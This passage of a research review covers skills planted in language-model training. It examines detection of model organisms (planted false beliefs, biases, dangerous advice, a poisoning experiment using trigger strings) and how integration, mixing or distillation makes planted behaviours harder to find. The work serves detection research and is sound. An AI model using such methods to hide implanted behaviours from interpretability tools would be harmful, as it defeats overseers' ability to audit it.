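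The study supports planting at a carefully chosen dose. At 0.1%, a small model trained for a couple of hours went through the same sequence of strategies as a model about 200 times its size trained on natural text. But the models differed in size and data, and Chan and colleagues say they can't establish what caused the phases in the large ones. The planted sentences were also present from the first step. If a team started planting at step 20,000, the model might already have left the frequency phase.

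### From copying to composition

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, followed a skill that models learn much later in training. Each of their prompts defines endings for four properties. In one example, "big" adds "-or", "small" adds "-il", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". The prompt shows three of the four combinations on made-up words, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model has to produce the missing one, "big many wug". The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the closest example will give "wug-or-um". The words and endings change in every prompt, so the model can't memorize them.

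Yang and colleagues also compared how much two parts of the prompt influenced the answer. They blocked the model's attention either to "-um" in the closest example or to "many" in the question, and measured how far each change shifted its preference between the copied and correct answers. In OLMo-2-7B, which had no planted data, the requested value ("many") gained influence long before accuracy rose.

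| Milestone in OLMo-2-7B | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Repeats the made-up word | 11 billion |
| Gives the first ending correctly | 76 billion |
| Writes combinations shown in the prompt | 224 billion |
| Gives the second ending correctly | 338 billion |
| Requested value gains more control than the closest example | 336 to 630 billion |
| Picks the missing combination from four options more often than chance | 1.46 trillion |
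| Writes the missing combination on 15% of prompts | 3.59 trillion |

All the dates except the one for the change in control come from curves fitted to the checkpoints. On a fresh set of prompts, control again changed between 336 and 630 billion tokens, and accuracy passed chance at 1.79 trillion. The model therefore had all the parts of the skill, and was giving more weight to the right part of the prompt, about a trillion tokens before it could reliably pick the answer.

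The order was similar in other models but less tidy. Seven of the 17 training runs that Yang and colleagues followed ended above chance. In all seven, the requested value first gained control no later than the checkpoint where accuracy first passed chance, although one run had already passed both points at its first public checkpoint. In an older OLMo model, control switched back and forth and settled only after accuracy began to rise. None of the runs that stayed below chance made a lasting switch.

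The gap also depended on the form of the task. When Yang and colleagues replaced the made-up words and endings with short codes, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy passed chance at about 143 billion tokens and the requested value gained control at about 168 billion. The two changes coincided within the uncertainty of these estimates. This ability therefore does not always show a long gap, even in a model trained without planted data.

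When Yang and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B directly on the task, which it hadn't learned in pretraining, the gap between the change in control and the rise in accuracy almost disappeared. They had predicted that control would change at least 250 steps before accuracy passed chance. In both runs, control changed at step 20, and accuracy passed chance at step 10 or 20. By step 50, accuracy was above 90%.

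Direct training also produced a much larger signal. Blocking the requested value eventually changed the fine-tuned model's preference by more than 20 nats, compared with 4.5 to 7.7 nats in the pretraining runs that ended above chance. By the end of those pretraining runs, the influence of the closest example had fallen to between 28% and 56% of its peak, while in the fine-tuned model it fluctuated without fading. The fine-tuned model may therefore have computed the same answers in a partly different way.

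Another of their experiments was closer to planting a skill. They resumed pretraining SmolLM2-1.7B after 2.1 trillion tokens and replaced 3% of the data with synthetic documents containing definitions of endings, followed by questions about them. By the first checkpoint, after 50 million tokens, of which only about 1.5 million were synthetic, the model almost always ranked the correct answer above the copied one and wrote the missing combination on 56% of prompts. After a billion tokens, it got nearly every prompt right.

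Natural passages had no such effect. Yang and colleagues trained other copies of the model on the same share of real passages that defined a term and used it later. After a billion tokens, these models still preferred the copied answer and wrote the correct one on about 1% of prompts. The difference suggests that scattered natural evidence teaches this skill far more slowly than a clean exercise. However, the synthetic documents also matched the test's format and repeatedly required the model to answer questions from the definitions. Yang and colleagues note that their comparison doesn't show which properties of the documents mattered.

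An experiment with a smaller model ruled out the explanation that the model needed to practise working out a missing combination. Documents that showed every requested combination elsewhere in the text worked about as well as documents that left one out.

Making planted data more natural can also change what it teaches. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite real passages as short exercises, each with a definition and a question that depended on it. Training on these exercises raised accuracy by 17.6 percentage points on a question-classification test with made-up labels, but it didn't improve accuracy on the missing-combination task. A team that replaced the synthetic documents with these exercises to be more realistic would therefore have planted a different skill.

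### The order of phases and the gaps between them

The two studies suggest that planted data can preserve the order in which a model changes its behaviour but often brings the changes closer together. In the entity-comparison runs, the order survived at a 0.1% dose, and one phase disappeared at 1%. In Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, where every example was about the task, the order disappeared. These results don't show that a higher dose always shortens the gaps, because the studies used different tasks and training methods, and Yang and colleagues started from a fully pretrained model that already had some parts of the skill.

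Sahasrabudhe's experiment is a counterexample to the simplest version of that conclusion. The model was trained only on the planted task, but it still showed signs of change well before the loss fell. Shuffling the codes that identified the right answers began to affect its predictions about halfway through the period before the drop. The model started from random parameters and had to learn everything the task required, which may be why these signs appeared before the loss fell.

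Compressed gaps affect tests of early-warning detectors differently from tests of detectors that only have to notice a transition. A detector that raises an alarm when the requested value gains control would have done so roughly 0.8 to 1.1 trillion tokens before accuracy rose in OLMo-2-7B. In the fine-tuned Pythia model, the alarm would have come at the same time as the rise in accuracy or ten steps later. A team that tested the detector only on the fine-tuned model would reject it as useless for forecasting, even though the signal was much stronger there. Clean objectives can therefore make a detector's hit rate look too high and its warning time look too short.

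In these experiments, no one planted a skill partway through pretraining and followed the phases closely. The SmolLM2-1.7B experiment comes closest, but control and accuracy had both passed their thresholds by the first checkpoint, only 24 steps after the synthetic documents appeared, so it is impossible to tell which changed first. A team planting the lookup task would need to save checkpoints every few steps at first. It would also need to test for partial strategies, such as giving the most frequent symbol or copying one from the question, because accuracy might stay near chance while the model moved from one strategy to another. Repeating the run at several doses would show when those phases begin to merge.

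## What models with planted behaviours show about ease of detection

No published study seems to compare how well stage detectors find skills planted in different ways. The closest evidence comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known unusual behaviour, usually by fine-tuning (a short extra round of training on a finished model). Researchers use them to test interpretability tools, which are meant to reveal what a model has learned. A stage detector instead has to identify when a model learned something during pretraining, but these experiments do test directly whether artificial insertion makes a behaviour easier to find.

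### Traces of the training topic in unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents that presented false claims as true, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. Six others had learned to give dangerous advice, six to play a guessing game about a secret word, and one to prefer cats.

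Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, unrelated to the training topic, through each fine-tuned model and the version from before fine-tuning. They then averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. When they converted these averages into the tokens they most resembled, 20% to 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the training topic, depending on the model. When they added the average difference to a model's activations as it generated text, its responses to unrelated requests resembled its fine-tuning data.

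They then asked GPT-5 to investigate each model and describe the purpose of its fine-tuning. GPT-5 could send a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. A second language model graded each description from 1 to 5, where 2 or higher meant that GPT-5 had identified the broad objective.

| Investigator had the activation results | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
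|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 91% of models | 30% of models |
| Yes | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| No | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With a weaker language model as the investigator, the gap was even wider, at 97% with the activation results and 12% without them. So interpreting the traces took little skill.

Models with planted behaviours would be poor tests if ordinary training left fainter traces than planting does. Minder and colleagues compared three models before and after general chat tuning and found little or no readable trace. This comparison is partly unfair because chat tuning covers so many subjects that there is no single topic to find. Models fine-tuned for a realistic but fairly narrow purpose, such as interpreting biomedical or satellite images, are a better comparison. Their traces were faint, but an investigator with only the activation results still did better than one with 50 prompts and no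 activation results. The traces therefore seem to weaken gradually as training data becomes broader.

### Why narrow training leaves a trace

Minder and colleagues' explanation is that all the fine-tuning samples share one concept. If every document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing "baking" whatever the input, because the training data contains no other text on which doing so would raise the loss.

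To test this, they removed the trace and measured the effect on the loss. If $h^{\text{ft}}$ and $h^{\text{base}}$ are the activations of the fine-tuned and original models on the same token, and $\bar\delta$ is the average difference, they replaced $h^{\text{ft}}$ with

$$h^{\text{ft}} - \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}\,\big(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}\big)$$

This resets the activation to its original value only along the direction of the trace. If the explanation is right, the loss should rise on the fine-tuning documents, where the trace is useful, and fall on ordinary text, where it interferes.

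In Minder and colleagues' test, the loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models. The loss on ordinary text fell in the Qwen and Llama models but rose slightly in the Gemma model. Resetting unrelated directions raised Gemma's loss by a similar amount. Minder and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning had changed Gemma's activations so much that any reset was disruptive. The test therefore supports their account in Qwen and Llama, but in Gemma it is inconclusive about the half that concerns ordinary text.

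Narrow fine-tuning doesn't always leave this kind of trace. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained models to give biased answers to medical questions, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman. They used the same activation method and found almost no tokens relevant to the bias, even when they mixed no unrelated data into the training set. This may be because they trained the models only on the choice of answer, and constantly representing "medicine" wouldn't help a model choose between options that are all medical. In pretraining, a model has to predict every token of the planted text, so in this respect planting a skill is more like training on the synthetic documents than on the medical answers.

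### What happens when researchers mix in other text

If the trace comes from a shared concept, adding text without that concept should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 synthetic documents in the training set and mixed in as many as 80,000 passages of web text. Even one web passage for every ten documents reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts, no investigator averaged a grade above 2. With twice as much web text as synthetic text, steering a model with the activation difference produced text hardly more similar to the training documents than usual, although some relevant tokens remained in the Qwen model.

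Mixing also made the models learn the false claims less well. This was clearest in the Llama model, which lost nearly all of its trace at the lowest level of mixing. Training on fewer synthetic documents also weakened both the trace and the learning. Some of the apparent benefit of mixing may therefore come from planting a weaker behaviour, which would be harder to detect however the researchers had planted it.

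The behaviour and the trace were easier to separate in the models that gave dangerous advice, where mixing in ordinary conversations weakened the trace but left most of the bad behaviour intact. Even on these mixed models, investigators with the activation results did better than investigators with 50 prompts and no activation results.

### The same behaviour planted in seven ways

A fair comparison of training methods needs models that show the planted behaviour equally strongly. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) aimed for this when they built 61 model organisms from two base models of about a billion parameters each. They planted three behaviours: repeating false claims about cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in discussions of military subjects.

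They trained most of the models after normal training, using one of three kinds of data: example conversations, synthetic documents, or preference pairs, which teach a model to favour one answer over another. They used each kind alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data, which makes six methods. For the seventh, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated the base model's preference training with a small number of pairs changed or added. These pairs made up 1.2% to 2.4% of the data. They made the Italian-food pairs by rewriting answers already in the data.

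Szablewski and colleagues measured a behaviour's strength as the share of 435 relevant prompts on which the model showed it. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until models with the same behaviour had similar scores. Nearly all scored within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. They also checked that the models rarely showed the behaviour on other prompts. They excluded a group of submarine models because an investigator could often identify the behaviour from unrelated conversations alone.

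Detectability still varied enormously. One of their tests converts the activation difference into probabilities for the next token and adds up the probability of tokens related to the behaviour. These are the results for the submarine models based on OLMo, measured at the last layer:

| Training method | Responses that mention submarines | Probability of related tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs integrated into the original data | 80.5% | 0.03 |
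| Preference pairs added later, mixed | 77.5% | 0.10 |
| Preference pairs added later, alone | 74.9% | 0.21 |
| Conversations added later, mixed | 76.6% | 0.16 |
| Conversations added later, alone | 75.2% | 0.69 |

The signal was 20 times as strong in the easiest model as in the hardest, even though the hardest mentioned submarines slightly more often. Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order changed their scores little, so the gaps between methods are probably not due to chance. However, most of the cake models were hard to detect, which left less room for their scores to vary.

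The integrated models were also among the hardest to interpret with other tools. One is the activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. An investigator using these descriptions identified the behaviour 10.8% of the time for integrated models, compared with an average of 41.1% across the trained models. The main exception was the Italian-food behaviour under the token test, where the integrated model scored highest, but its score was no higher than Szablewski and colleagues would expect from noise.

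There are at least two possible reasons why integration made detection harder. The planted pairs were scattered among hundreds of thousands of others, so there was less to gain from representing the behaviour all the time. The integrated models also went through ordinary preference training in the same stage, so a comparison with the checkpoint from before that stage would include everything else they had learned, which could hide the planted behaviour. A stage detector that compares pretraining checkpoints has the same difficulty with both planted and natural abilities.

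### Mixing had inconsistent effects at equal strength

Szablewski and colleagues did not find that mixing in unrelated data reliably made behaviours harder to detect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models, mixing substantially lowered the detection rate in two, raised it in two, and made little difference in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' results, even though Szablewski and colleagues used as much unrelated data as planted data.

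Matching for strength may explain part of the disagreement. Minder and colleagues kept the amount of planted data fixed, so their mixed models learned the false claims less well. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to compensate. When they trained OLMo cake models on preference pairs, they used about 6,750 pairs about cakes for the mixed model and about 2,700 for the unmixed one. The extra planted data may have restored some of the signal that mixing removed. The studies also used different tools and training data. One data set that Szablewski and colleagues used for mixing was about 36% duplicates, so it was less varied than they had intended.

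Unexpectedly, submarine models were generally harder to detect when a language model had written all the planted data than when it had edited answers from existing data sets. We therefore can't assume that data from a more natural source will make a behaviour harder to detect.

Szablewski and colleagues also distilled their model organisms by training new models on their responses. The new models showed the planted behaviour about as often as the originals, but an investigator using activation oracles identified it only 16.3% of the time on average. The researchers suggest that the original training data had an unnatural style that made the behaviour easier to detect. The new models learned from text that another model wrote in its ordinary style, so they may not have picked up the unnatural one.

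Artificial training can make detection harder as well as easier. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models and found that the token test worked better on those that had kept more of the base model's general knowledge and conversational ability. The test's success had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. In their own medical models, the direction of the correlation depended on the bias. Among models with a racial bias, those with better medical knowledge revealed more about the bias, while among models with a gender bias, those with better conversational ability revealed less. These are only correlations, but they are evidence against assuming that every departure from normal training inflates detection scores.

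### When an implanted fact looks like ordinary knowledge

The content researchers plant can matter as much as the method they use to plant it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught models false claims of varying plausibility by training them on synthetic documents mixed with an equal number of web pages. Some claims concerned events too recent to be in the models' original training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in 2025. Others contradicted basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

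They tested whether the models represented these claims in the same way as true statements. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to distinguish true general knowledge from false. It classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts those claims had replaced as false. The most implausible claims were the main exception.

Then they made the test harder to pass. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single model and added 20 topics they had not implanted. They trained probes to tell true from false on 59 of these 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. This time the probes identified most of the implanted false claims. The probes failed on all the claims about very recent events and on three of the five about slightly older events that the model might already have known.

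One probe could therefore classify implanted claims as ordinary knowledge while another distinguished the same claims from it. Slocum and colleagues warn that the second kind of probe may have responded to quirks of the synthetic documents. These used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did, and the probe relied partly on how "normal" a statement seemed. They included true implanted facts to stop the probe from simply detecting synthetic text, but this couldn't rule out every such difference.

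Like the plausible claims, the lookup table contradicts nothing in ordinary text, because its symbols are made up. Replacing them with familiar words might make the table stand out more on this measure, since some pairs would conflict with what the model has already learned. This is only a guess, because the probes tested whether models treated statements as true, which is quite different from learning arbitrary pairs.

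### Does the problem carry over to pretraining?

The dose is the strongest reason to doubt it. A 1% dose has 99 ordinary tokens for every planted one, and a 0.1% dose has 999. Minder and colleagues tested mixtures with at most two web passages for every planted document.

Their explanation also implies that a constant trace would be a bad bargain for a model in pretraining. Suppose that representing the planted topic all the time saves $a$ nats on each planted token and costs $b$ nats on each ordinary one. If planted data is a share $r$ of the tokens, the trace lowers the total loss only when

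$$r\,a > (1-r)\,b$$

With no ordinary text in the mix, any saving is enough. At a dose of one third, $a$ has to be more than twice $b$, and at 0.1%, more than 999 times $b$. The model would do much better if it represented the lookup table only when the symbols appear. Szablewski and colleagues make a related prediction, that behaviours planted at earlier stages of training will be progressively harder to detect, but they didn't test it.

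This argument applies only to traces in unrelated text. A team testing a stage detector would often give it planted lines, and mixing those lines with other training data doesn't make them less distinctive. The loss on each lookup answer falls by about 4 nats when the model learns the table, whether planted data makes up all of the training set or a thousandth of it. High dilution therefore weakens the case that planted skills leave unrealistically obvious traces throughout a model, but it doesn't address the concerns about their symbols, templates and correlated losses.

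The evidence that ease of detection depends on construction method is harder to dismiss. Szablewski and colleagues' integrated data made up only a small percentage of the training mix, and activation oracles still revealed the planted behaviour in some of those models. Their results also varied with the behaviour, the base model and the tool, and the ranking of training methods from easiest to hardest to detect often changed too. There is no obvious reason why results from stage detectors wouldn't vary in the same way. If a detector finds a lookup table written in symbols, we don't know whether it would find the same table written as prose or as questions and answers. A set of controls built from one template has much the same weakness as a medical study that recruits only clear-cut cases.

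A team comparing several versions of a planted skill should also match them for strength, as Szablewski and colleagues did. If the model gets 98% of answers right on the version with symbols and 60% on the prose version, a detector may find only the symbol version because the model learned the prose version less well. The team could raise the dose of the prose version until both reach 98%, but then the doses would differ, and the model might learn the prose version at a different speed. Because many stage detectors find abrupt changes more easily, the team should match the versions on both final accuracy and the time each skill takes to go from 10% to 90% learned. If it can't match both, it could run each version at several doses and compare detection rates among runs with similar learning curves.

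## Whether planted data disturbs the rest of the training run

Suppose a detector raises an alarm at step 26,000 of the run with the lookup table, but not at that step of an otherwise identical run without it. The detector could have found the table, or the planted data could have brought forward a natural transition that would otherwise have come at step 29,000. Such a shift would also cause scoring errors if the team used the dates of natural transitions in the unplanted run to score alarms in the planted one. It would do less harm if the team could date every transition in the planted run itself, but the team can't do this for most natural transitions.

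### Four kinds of disturbance

Planted lines replace some of the ordinary text the model would otherwise see, but this matters little at a low dose. Suppose a natural transition requires a fixed amount of ordinary text and would have come 10,000 steps after planting began. A 0.1% dose would delay it by about 10 steps, and a 5% dose by about 530.

Learning the planted task can also interfere with natural abilities by changing weights they rely on or using capacity they need. Even if the gradients are almost orthogonal, small effects could add up over 100,000 steps.

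Transfer works in the opposite direction. To answer a lookup line, the model has to find the symbol eight tokens back. A model that develops an attention head for this might learn some natural pattern sooner than it otherwise would.

As with the made-up symbols, a detector may wrongly flag the sudden change in the data at step 20,000 as learning.

### Ten experiments in one training run

*Train Once, Answer All* reports the most thorough published check on side effects. Sebastian Bordt and Martin Pawelczyk retrained OLMo-2 1B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, for 100,000 steps on 210 billion tokens while running ten experiments on it at once. Apart from the experimental changes, they kept the public model's architecture, starting weights and training batches so that the public model could serve as the unmodified run.

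| Experiment | Tokens changed | What went in |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacements | 1.5 billion | Other ordinary text |
| Removal of memorized passages | 1.1 billion | Other ordinary text |
| Canaries | 246 million | Conversations, most with secret tokens |
| Poisoning | 235 million | Trigger strings and unwanted responses |
| Watermarks | 210 million | Random noise added to input embeddings |
| Mathematical reasoning | 180 million | Synthetic school problems |
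| News articles | 152 million | Articles repeated up to 100 times |
| Benchmark contamination | 106 million | Test questions with their answers |
| Invented facts | 26 million | Paraphrases of four fictional texts |
| Forgetting | 19 million | Whole batches of other ordinary text |

The experiments changed 1.8% of the data, and some had large effects on the abilities they targeted. The maths problems made up 0.09% of the tokens, almost the same share as the lookup table. The modified model solved 99.6% of one-step problems and 51.5% of five-step problems, compared with 39.2% and 5.8% for the unmodified model. A version with 179 million parameters did poorly even on the simplest problems. Five of the experiments were replications, and all five reproduced the earlier work's main findings, which suggests that running the experiments together didn't distort them much.

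The planted data barely changed the rest of the run. The training losses of the modified and unmodified models rose and fell together from batch to batch, even after 70% of training, and their weight norms grew at nearly the same rate. The final validation loss was 2.6100 for the modified model and 2.6088 for the unmodified one. Their accuracy on 10,000 held-out benchmark questions was 55.15% and 55.51%, respectively. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so chance could easily explain the difference.

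In a small additional test, Bordt and Pawelczyk reordered the training data for the first ten steps. The new order seemed to change the loss more than all the experiments did.

These results are reassuring about the model's overall quality, but less of the training data was unusual than the 1.8% of tokens that were changed. About 70% of the changed tokens were ordinary text from the same source, so swapping them in was close to reshuffling the data. Only 250 million tokens, or 0.12% of the total, were things like canaries, triggers and noise. Most of the experimental data was also spread evenly through the run, so there was little of the sudden shift in data that planting from step 20,000 would cause.

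The accuracy comparison also has a weakness, because its held-out questions came from the same seven benchmarks as the planted ones. Training on the planted questions may have raised the modified model's score on the held-out ones and hidden a small loss elsewhere.

The biggest gap for testing stage detectors is that Bordt and Pawelczyk compared losses, weight norms and benchmark scores, but not the timing of natural transitions. Suppose a natural ability lowers the total loss by 0.001 nats, and planting delays it by 3,000 steps. The loss curves with and without planting would differ by at most 0.001 nats for those 3,000 steps and then meet again. They would look identical on a plot of the whole run, and the final losses and benchmark scores would match. A detector tested on that ability could still be off by 3,000 steps.

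### Testing whether experiments affect one another

A team that plants several skills in one run also needs to know whether they affect one another. Let $Y_i^S$ be the outcome of experiment $i$ when the run includes the set of experiments $S$. *Train Once, Answer All* defines a set of experiments as independent if

$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \stackrel{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\}\cup T}$$

for every experiment $i$ and every set $T$ of the others. The symbol $\stackrel{d}{=}$ means that the two outcomes have the same probability distribution. In other words, an experiment's result doesn't depend on which other experiments share the run.

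Checking this directly for ten experiments would mean training with every possible combination, which is 1,024 runs before any repeats. Bordt and Pawelczyk use a cheaper approximation:

1. Take a checkpoint of the unmodified model and continue training it for 100 steps, with about 1% of the data replaced by data from experiment $j$.
2. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments, and record how much each one changed.
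3. Repeat this for every experiment, then once more with the data from all of them together.

The result is a table with one row per training condition and one column per outcome. Large changes off the diagonal mean that one experiment affects another. Training for 2,000 steps with no experimental data, and measuring every outcome every 100 steps, gave an estimate of how much the scores vary by chance.

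They first tried the method on public benchmarks, where they expected to find connections. Training on answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They found no such connections in their own experiments, either in this model or in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. They couldn't include the removal of memorized passages in the test, because the checkpoint had already been trained on those passages many times.

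They also varied the proportion of planted data. At 0.001%, it generally had no measurable effect. At 0.1%, accuracy on the simplest maths problems rose by 20 points in 100 steps, with no detectable effect on unrelated experiments. At 5%, the validation loss rose slightly. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that sudden shifts in the data disrupt pretraining. These short runs resumed with the optimizer's saved state and no warm-up, which is close to what happens when planting begins during a run.

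A test lasting 100 steps can't detect interference that builds up slowly. It also can't show whether planting makes a natural transition come earlier or later, unless the checkpoint is just before one. A team could adapt the test by starting from a checkpoint shortly before a natural transition and training until the transition is over, with and without the planted data.

### Damage from repeated data

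Planted data is often repetitive, and repetition can do far more damage than displacement alone. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In one set of runs, 90% of the tokens were unique and 10% came from a smaller pool that the model saw repeatedly. They kept that share fixed and varied the size of the pool, so a smaller pool meant more repeats.

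Repeating a large pool a few times or a tiny pool very many times did little harm, and the worst results came in between. When 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as one half its size. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a pool in this range is small enough for the model to memorize but large enough that doing so uses up much of its capacity. The damage peaked where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero, so a team can use that loss as a warning sign.

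The overall loss can also hide damage to particular abilities. When repeated text made up 3% of the data and was repeated the most harmful number of times, the overall loss was no worse than that of a model 15% smaller. But on a test of copying a repeated paragraph, the model performed like one with as little as a third of its parameters. The attention pattern that identifies induction heads also weakened more than the overall loss suggested. A team therefore can't conclude from two similar loss curves that induction heads are unaffected.

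Heavy repetition can create what look like new stages of training. In some runs with 90% repeated data, the loss on ordinary text fell, rose in the middle of training and fell again. With 50%, the loss had a long plateau instead of a rise. A detector that marked the ends of the plateau would have found a real change, but one caused by the planted data.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with training lengths scaled to the size of each model. Repeated text again made up 10% of the tokens, and damage again peaked at an intermediate number of repeats. The worst setting raised the loss by 1.0% to 4.2%. For their largest model, with 344 million parameters, the increase was equivalent to wasting about a third of the computing power, though that estimate depends on a curve fitted to only six runs.

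The most harmful pool of repeated tokens grew with the size of the model. About 50,000 tokens repeated 1,400 times did the most harm to a model with 34 million parameters, while about 4.5 million tokens repeated 155 times did the most harm to one with 344 million. Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated samples, so the peak may not be specific to language models.

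How many times data can usefully be repeated also depends on the training recipe. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that adjusting the batch size increased the number of useful passes through an entire data set from 8 to 20 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that repeating a subject area eventually made the loss rise, in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

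The lookup table probably doesn't cause this kind of damage. Its lines are random combinations that almost never repeat. Each pair recurs more than a million times by the end of the run, but the whole table contains only 64 choices among 64 symbols, or 384 bits. A few million tokens of invented biographies, with each biography shown a hundred times, would be riskier. But the dose in these studies was at least 3%, so they don't show how much damage the same pool would do at 0.1%. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's run, the canaries, news articles and benchmark questions together made up only about 0.24% of the tokens, though some items were repeated up to 144 times.

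### Synthetic data placed before ordinary text

Planted data can also help a model learn natural text. The clearest tests come from pre-pretraining, in which researchers train a model on synthetic data and then on ordinary text. For the synthetic data, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used grids of cells in which a small random network repeatedly updates each cell from its neighbours. To predict how a grid will change, a model has to work out the network's update rule from earlier grids in the same sequence.

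Models with 1.6 and 3 billion parameters that first trained on 164 million tokens of this data finished ordinary training with a perplexity 4% to 6% lower than models that skipped it. They also matched the final performance of those models with fewer tokens, a speed-up of 1.3 to 1.6 times. Lee and colleagues found that most of the benefit came through the attention layers.

This could affect the timing of natural transitions, because many of them seem to depend on attention. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns that Pythia models had just after acquiring an ability and inserted them into the preceding checkpoint. Changing only a small set of heads recovered most of the missing performance.

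In a preliminary experiment, they also tested directly whether synthetic data changes when natural abilities emerge. They trained models with 160 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, using the Pythia recipe. They compared models that had first trained on cellular automata or Dyck languages (artificial languages made of matching brackets) with models trained from scratch. Both groups used the same four seeds, the numbers that determine the random starting weights.

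| Ability | Effect of training on synthetic data first |
|---|---|
| Repeating a phrase from earlier in the text | Emerged earlier with both kinds of data |
| Continuing a numbered list | No consistent effect |
| Working out who received an object | Emerged in one seed with cellular automata and in no other model |
| Copying a string of numbers | Did not emerge in any model |

The first result held even when Baherwani and colleagues counted the synthetic tokens as part of training. This is evidence that synthetic data can change when one natural transition happens while leaving the timing of another roughly the same. But they warn that four seeds are too few for firm conclusions, given how much the timing varies anyway.

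Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, give reasons to doubt that the overall benefits are large or lasting. They reproduced one of Lee and colleagues' results and found a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. Changing only the scale of the random starting embeddings then improved the model without synthetic data by 9.0%, and the advantage of the cellular automata disappeared. In further experiments with the best starting weights for each method, synthetic data helped when the model saw only 50 or 100 million tokens of ordinary text, but not at 1 billion.

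Stern and colleagues also found that the models began to get worse at the synthetic tasks as soon as the data switched to ordinary text. The same happened when the early data was computer code, even though most of its tokens also occur in ordinary text. When synthetic data instead made up 5% of every batch, the model kept improving at the synthetic tasks, but its loss on ordinary text did not improve significantly. If a team stops planting data partway through a run, the skill may fade, creating a second change for detectors to find.

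The lookup task is likely to produce less transfer than these methods. Its dose is far lower, planting begins after 40 billion tokens of ordinary text, and the same table applies to every line, so the model doesn't have to infer a new rule each time. But average loss is a poor guide here too, and the experiment by Baherwani and colleagues suggests that a team has to check individual abilities.

### How much natural transitions vary anyway

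Two runs with different seeds won't reach a natural transition at the same step, even if neither contains planted data. Comparing one planted run with one unplanted run that used a different seed therefore gives almost no evidence about whether the planted data disturbed training. If the runs differ by 800 steps, the team needs to know whether changing the seed alone often produces a gap that large. If it does, the planted run is still fairly typical for that training setup.

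Howe's 30 small models formed induction heads between steps 5,650 and 7,400. If the formation steps were normally distributed, that range would correspond to a standard deviation of about 430 steps. By that rough measure, a shift of 100 steps would be small and a shift of 2,000 would be very large.

Some abilities appear in some training runs but not others. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a model with 500 million parameters, gave its last attention layer and output layer new random weights, and continued training it. They did this 80 times for each of several mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions.

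When the questions made up 5% of the data, most of the 80 models scored close to 0%, because they hadn't learned to answer in the right format. At 10%, the models split into two groups, one still close to 0% and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or higher. The two groups at 10% were also visible in the loss, so the split wasn't caused by scoring answers as right or wrong.

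Zhao and colleagues suggest that abilities compete for limited capacity in smaller models, and that which ones succeed depends partly on chance. If so, planting a skill might make a natural ability less likely to appear without changing when it appears in the runs where it does. A team that compared only the average time of appearance would miss this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in the share of runs where the ability appears, a team would need about 80 planted and 80 unplanted runs with unrelated seeds.

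### Paired runs and sham insertions

A team can remove much of this variation by comparing runs that share a seed and a data order. This is fairly easy for the lookup task. A 0.1% dose fills about one of the 1,024 sequences in each Pythia batch, so the runs can differ only in that sequence. They can also share everything up to step 20,000, so the team needs to train that part only once per seed.

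Pairing doesn't remove chance completely. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained network, changed the copy very slightly, and trained both in exactly the same way. Changing as little as one weight early in training reliably led the two networks to different solutions. The same change later did not, although larger changes still could. Planted text changes the weights too, so a planted run might drift away from its partner for reasons unrelated to the skill.

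The team therefore needs more than a planted run and an unmodified one. For each seed, it could train four versions from step 20,000. The reserved sequence would contain the original text in the first version, different ordinary text in the second, lookup lines with scrambled answers (the sham insertion) in the third, and correct lookup lines in the fourth.

| Comparison | What a consistent difference would show |
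|---|---|
| Different ordinary text against original text | How far runs drift apart after any small change |
| Sham against different ordinary text | Effects of displacement, the jolt and the new symbols |
| Correct lines against sham | Interference or transfer from learning the table |

The sham has to start at the same step and use the same dose as the real lines, so that it also exposes any detector that only tracks the intervention, as one of Howe's detectors mostly did.

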